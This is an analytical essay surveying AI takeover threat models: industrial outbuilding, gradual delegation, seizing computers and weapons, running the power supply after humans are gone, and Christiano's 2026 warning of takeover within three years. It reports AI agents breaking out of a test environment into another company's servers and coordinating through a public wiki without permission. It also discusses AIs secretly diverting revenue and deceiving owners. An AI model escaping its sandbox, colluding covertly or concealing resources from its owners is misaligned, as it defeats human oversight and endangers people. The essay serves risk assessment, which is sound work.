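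But Cotra also thinks that once AI greatly sped up AI research, a gap of a few months would mean a much larger difference in ability than it does now. If she is right, the close race of the past few years doesn't show that the race will stay close.

### Outbuilding humanity

An AI that planned to take over by making more weapons and machines than everyone else would need a great deal of headroom, as well as full automation or at least human workers who kept building whatever it asked for. Davidson and Hadshar say that many routes to takeover involve AI control of new physical infrastructure, so a faster industrial explosion would let AI overthrow humanity sooner. Binder says that an automated economy could make more of every kind of weapon than any rival, while needing no workers to build them and fewer and fewer soldiers to use them.

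Superintelligent AI could begin this before robots are ready by directing human workers, which *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027* describes as a possible intermediate step towards a robot economy. The workers would speed up the early stages, but they would also know what they were building and could stop working.

### Handing over control gradually

People might also lose control without anyone defeating them. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano imagined humanity delegating its work to something like 100 billion AI employees. People would eventually be unable to reverse the change, because almost everyone doing anything in the world would be an AI that didn't want them to.

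This can happen without any rise in world output. If AI systems did nine-tenths of the work, people would lose most of what they consumed by switching them off. But this route does require enough headroom on individual tasks to persuade people to hand over the work. Grace notes that AI systems have a serious disadvantage as employees, since nobody can be sure what their goals are. Suppose an AI manager would save a firm 5 per cent of its yearly costs, but with a 1 per cent chance of a disaster costing ten times that year's costs. The expected loss from a disaster is 10 per cent of yearly costs, so the firm should refuse. If the manager would save 50 per cent, the firm should probably accept, and competitors who refused might go out of business.

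Citizens could lose influence over their governments. Binder argues that states have had to listen to citizens partly because they needed them as taxpayers and soldiers. Rulers who live on oil revenue can often ignore their people, and full automation could put every government in that position. Automation by itself would give power to whoever owned the machines, and would lead to an AI takeover only if the owners then lost control of them.

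### Seizing what already exists

An AI could take over existing computers, companies or weapons without increasing output, but only if there is enough headroom for it to beat the people and software that guard them. If it were much better than these opponents at finding weaknesses, planning or deception, it might gain control of a great deal without producing anything.

Ortutay (2026), in *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*, reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned in September that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months. In July, OpenAI's models had broken out of a test environment and into the servers of the AI company Hugging Face. Sceptics reply that the agents were pursuing goals people had set for them, and the computer scientist Vishal Misra blamed extremely lax security.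 These replies weaken the incident as evidence that AI will seek power, but they are less reassuring about what AI could do if it did.

Jake Steckler, a former US Army company commander, argues in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios* (2026) that an AI could control the internet without being close to controlling an army. He thinks it would have to take over existing weapons, build its own, or persuade or threaten armed forces into standing down. The United States has more than two million troops, and its weapons are mostly under guard, operated by people and disconnected from the internet. Steckler was responsible for about $400 million of equipment, including attack helicopters and drones. He says a swarm of AI agents could have disabled virtually none of it, even with total control of the internet and the power grid.

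Cotra expects armed forces to change, because each country will need AI to defend itself against the others' AI. Steckler expects the change to be slow. Some American cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, and the country's nuclear command system used eight-inch floppy disks until 2019. His account is good evidence against a military takeover in the next year or two, but weaker evidence against one in the 2030s, since a country at war can buy drones much faster than a peacetime bureaucracy replaces old equipment. How much control armies give up will also depend on headroom. A general has little reason to trust an AI that fights slightly better than his officers, but he may feel he has no choice if it fights far better and the enemy has one too.

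### Keeping the power on afterwards

An AI that seized control would still need electricity, spare parts and eventually new chips. If it killed or lost the people who supply them, and couldn't do their work itself, it would soon stop running. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra calls an AI population "self-sufficient" if it could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely after every human suddenly died. With hardware like today's, its robots would have to repair power stations, mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and construct buildings to house them.

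Cotra thinks this might exist within five years and is more likely than not within ten. She debated the question with the journalist Timothy B. Lee in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*. Lee's median estimate is 50 years. He gives it less than a 10 per cent chance of happening within 20 years and a 10 or 20 per cent chance of never happening.

Cotra and Lee disagree first about robots. Like Binder, Cotra thinks poor control holds robots back more than poor bodies do. Lee doubts that robots' hands are good enough, and he thinks durability is just as important, because a robot that goes back to the factory every week with a worn-out elbow motor can't replace a worker. He recalls writing about small delivery robots that seemed ready to spread everywhere. Six years later, the company behind them had grown a lot, but the robots were still uncommon.

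Knowledge is the other difficulty. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but left the machines and textbooks behind, it could take the rest of humanity decades to restart the plants, because much of the knowledge exists only in the heads of people who look after particular machines. Cotra replies that chipmakers have good commercial reasons to train AI on that knowledge first. A more capable AI might also recover it through reading and trial and error.

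Self-sufficiency requires an AI to do a very wide range of jobs, but it needn't do any of them better than people. An AI population that ran every mine and factory at half of human efficiency could survive, provided it replaced equipment as fast as it wore out. Its self-reproduction rate, in input-output terms, would only have to stay above zero. An AI trying to outbuild humanity would need a rate high enough to overtake a human economy that was also growing.

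A small AI population might survive for years before it could make chips. Electricity grids could fail within days or weeks without staff, but solar panels last for decades. On Carlsmith's central estimate, today's servers would use 400 watts to match one human brain. Each copy would then need about ten square metres of panels at a sunny site, plus batteries for the night. Robots could collect spare chips from abandoned buildings, but the AIs would still have to learn to make new ones before the old ones ran out, with far less computing power than AI has today.

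The AI could also keep people alive and working. Cotra thinks AI systems might securely control the world while still depending on humans for important physical tasks. Lee agrees that AI could in theory run a society of people wearing cameras and earpieces at least a decade before robots could do everything, though he hopes people wouldn't put up with it. Cotra thinks a few thousand people might be enough alongside millions of robots, while Lee expects the AI would need tens of millions, because somebody has to be at every mine and up every telephone pole. The number matters because an AI might find a few thousand willing helpers, but tens of millions of unwilling workers could bring it down by going on strike.

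### Loyal tools and legal owners

People facing a hostile AI will have their own AI tools. Grace expects independent AI agents to keep a clear advantage in fast-moving situations, where people lose time by stopping to consult a tool. That delay hardly matters on a large scientific project.

Such tools help only if they stay loyal. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, argues in Cold Takes that a balance of power between different companies' AIs gives no protection if the AIs coordinate against people. Cotra suggests that the systems running the American and Chinese armed forces might cooperate to remove both governments. OpenAI found that its agents had used a public wiki as a message board, which is some evidence that AI agents can coordinate without permission, though these agents all belonged to one company. Systems from rival countries might have goals that conflict with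 one another's as much as with ours.

Ownership is a second obstacle. Grace expects AI systems to sell their work in the ordinary economy, much as a household does, rather than accumulate their own private technology. Customers would then get the results, and the AI's owner would get the money.

Karnofsky replies that AI systems could acquire property through human allies, or trick a company into believing that its servers were doing useful work. If AI systems ran a tenth of today's economy and secretly kept a thousandth of what they produced, they would have about $12 billion a year. That would pay for many servers and a lot of human help, but it is far less than their owners would keep. To outbuild humanity, AI systems would have to take control of the businesses they ran. The owners' legal rights would then matter only as far as courts and police could still enforce them.

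### Whether people would see it coming

Shahin Kaveh, a physicist and science-fiction writer, objects in *Why AI Won’t Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever* (2026) that takeover stories treat the physical world like a computer to be hacked. Moving enough material around the globe to build a machine civilisation takes a long time, and he thinks nobody could prepare a coordinated worldwide attack without being detected.

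People would have some time to act before a hostile sector outproduced the rest of the world. Suppose they become alarmed when it reaches 10 per cent of world industry. If the rest stays the same size, the sector needs another 3.2 years to overtake it if it doubles every year, or about 13 months if it doubles every four months. Bombing a power station or blocking copper shipments takes much less time.

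People could see the factories go up, however, and still not recognise a threat. They would probably build most of them on purpose, because they were profitable, and a factory run by a disloyal AI would look much like one run by a loyal AI. Karnofsky compares the situation to a revolution, in which people avoid hopeless attacks on the government and then act quickly once they think they can win. Governments would also be reluctant to halt their own growth while rivals continued. So a long build-up gives useful warning only if people can check what the AI systems intend, or agree in advance on a limit to its size.

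### Cleverness and power

Grace also doubts that greater intelligence reliably brings power. Elephants are far cleverer than gnats but don't rule them. Money, allies, social standing and a reputation for honesty all help people gain power, and an AI might start with none of them.

In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) expect superintelligent AI to surpass people substantially in economic and military ability as well as in science. They point to Go, where AI went in one year from never having won a match against even the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best. Kaveh thinks board games are misleading here, because you can be confident that the better chess player will win even if you can't guess how, while a better planner in the physical world may still run out of fuel.

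In human politics, position seems to matter at least as much as brilliance. Stalin took over the Soviet Union without superhuman intelligence. His post as the Communist Party's general secretary let him promote loyal officials and wait for his rivals to weaken. Grace's objection is therefore strong when applied to a clever AI with no role in society, but much weaker when applied to AI systems that already run a company's computers, handle its money and advise its directors.

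### Christiano's three-year warning

Christiano opened a series of lectures in Toronto in November 2026 by saying there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he defined a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursuing their own goals run the world as humans do now, and anyone who tries to stop them is as powerless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He put the risk at "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible. He hoped that governments would slow development down, but thought the risk would still be exceptionally high if they did.

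A week later, Christiano gave shorter-term estimates in an interview, Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*. He put the risk of takeover over the next year nearer to 10 per cent than 1 per cent, and significantly above 10 per cent if developers took no precautions that slowed them down. He also saw perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year at the present pace. If a takeover that soon required superintelligence, his figures would imply that a superintelligence built without such precautions had well over a 30 per cent chance of taking control within the year. These are personal judgements, and he said he was speaking as a private citizen.

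*On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Christiano explaining his main short-term concern, which is that AI is automating AI research. More and better AI researchers would produce still better AI, and at some point people would be unable to control it. Slowing down then would be painful, because someone could steal the models or methods and race ahead. *Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026) summarises the scenario Christiano has in mind. A rogue group of agents takes effective control of the AI company that made it and copies itself elsewhere. Billions of copies then take over the internet's infrastructure and finally overthrow the US government.

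None of these steps requires factories to multiply. Three years would also be too short for an AI to outbuild humanity by the methods in Binder's calculations. Robots can't yet do most manual jobs, and even if they could, the economy would take several years to reorganise before its first doubling. After that, a sector with 1 per cent of world industry would need more than two years to outbuild humanity, even at the fastest rate in the table.

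Christiano's warning depends on headroom in mental work. He expects AI to become so much better than people at almost everything that they would have very little chance of competing with it. That requires a lot of room for improvement, first in AI research itself and then in hacking, planning and persuasion. The results in mathematics make such headroom more plausible, but an AI proving theorems doesn't face opponents trying to switch it off, as an AI trying to take power would. If AI research soon ran into diminishing returns, or if defenders with loyal AI tools could nearly keep up, his estimates would be too high.

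Steckler's objection that armies don't run on the internet also applies to the warning, as does the problem of keeping power stations staffed afterwards. An AI could solve the staffing problem if people kept working, whether for pay, under threat or without realising who was in charge. Christiano wants developers to stop improving their training algorithms until their security is good enough to prevent theft. He thinks this could take six to twelve months or somewhat less, and admits that few people share his view. Such a pause would slow the growth in mental ability that worries him, whereas a limit on robot factories would do little to slow it within three years.
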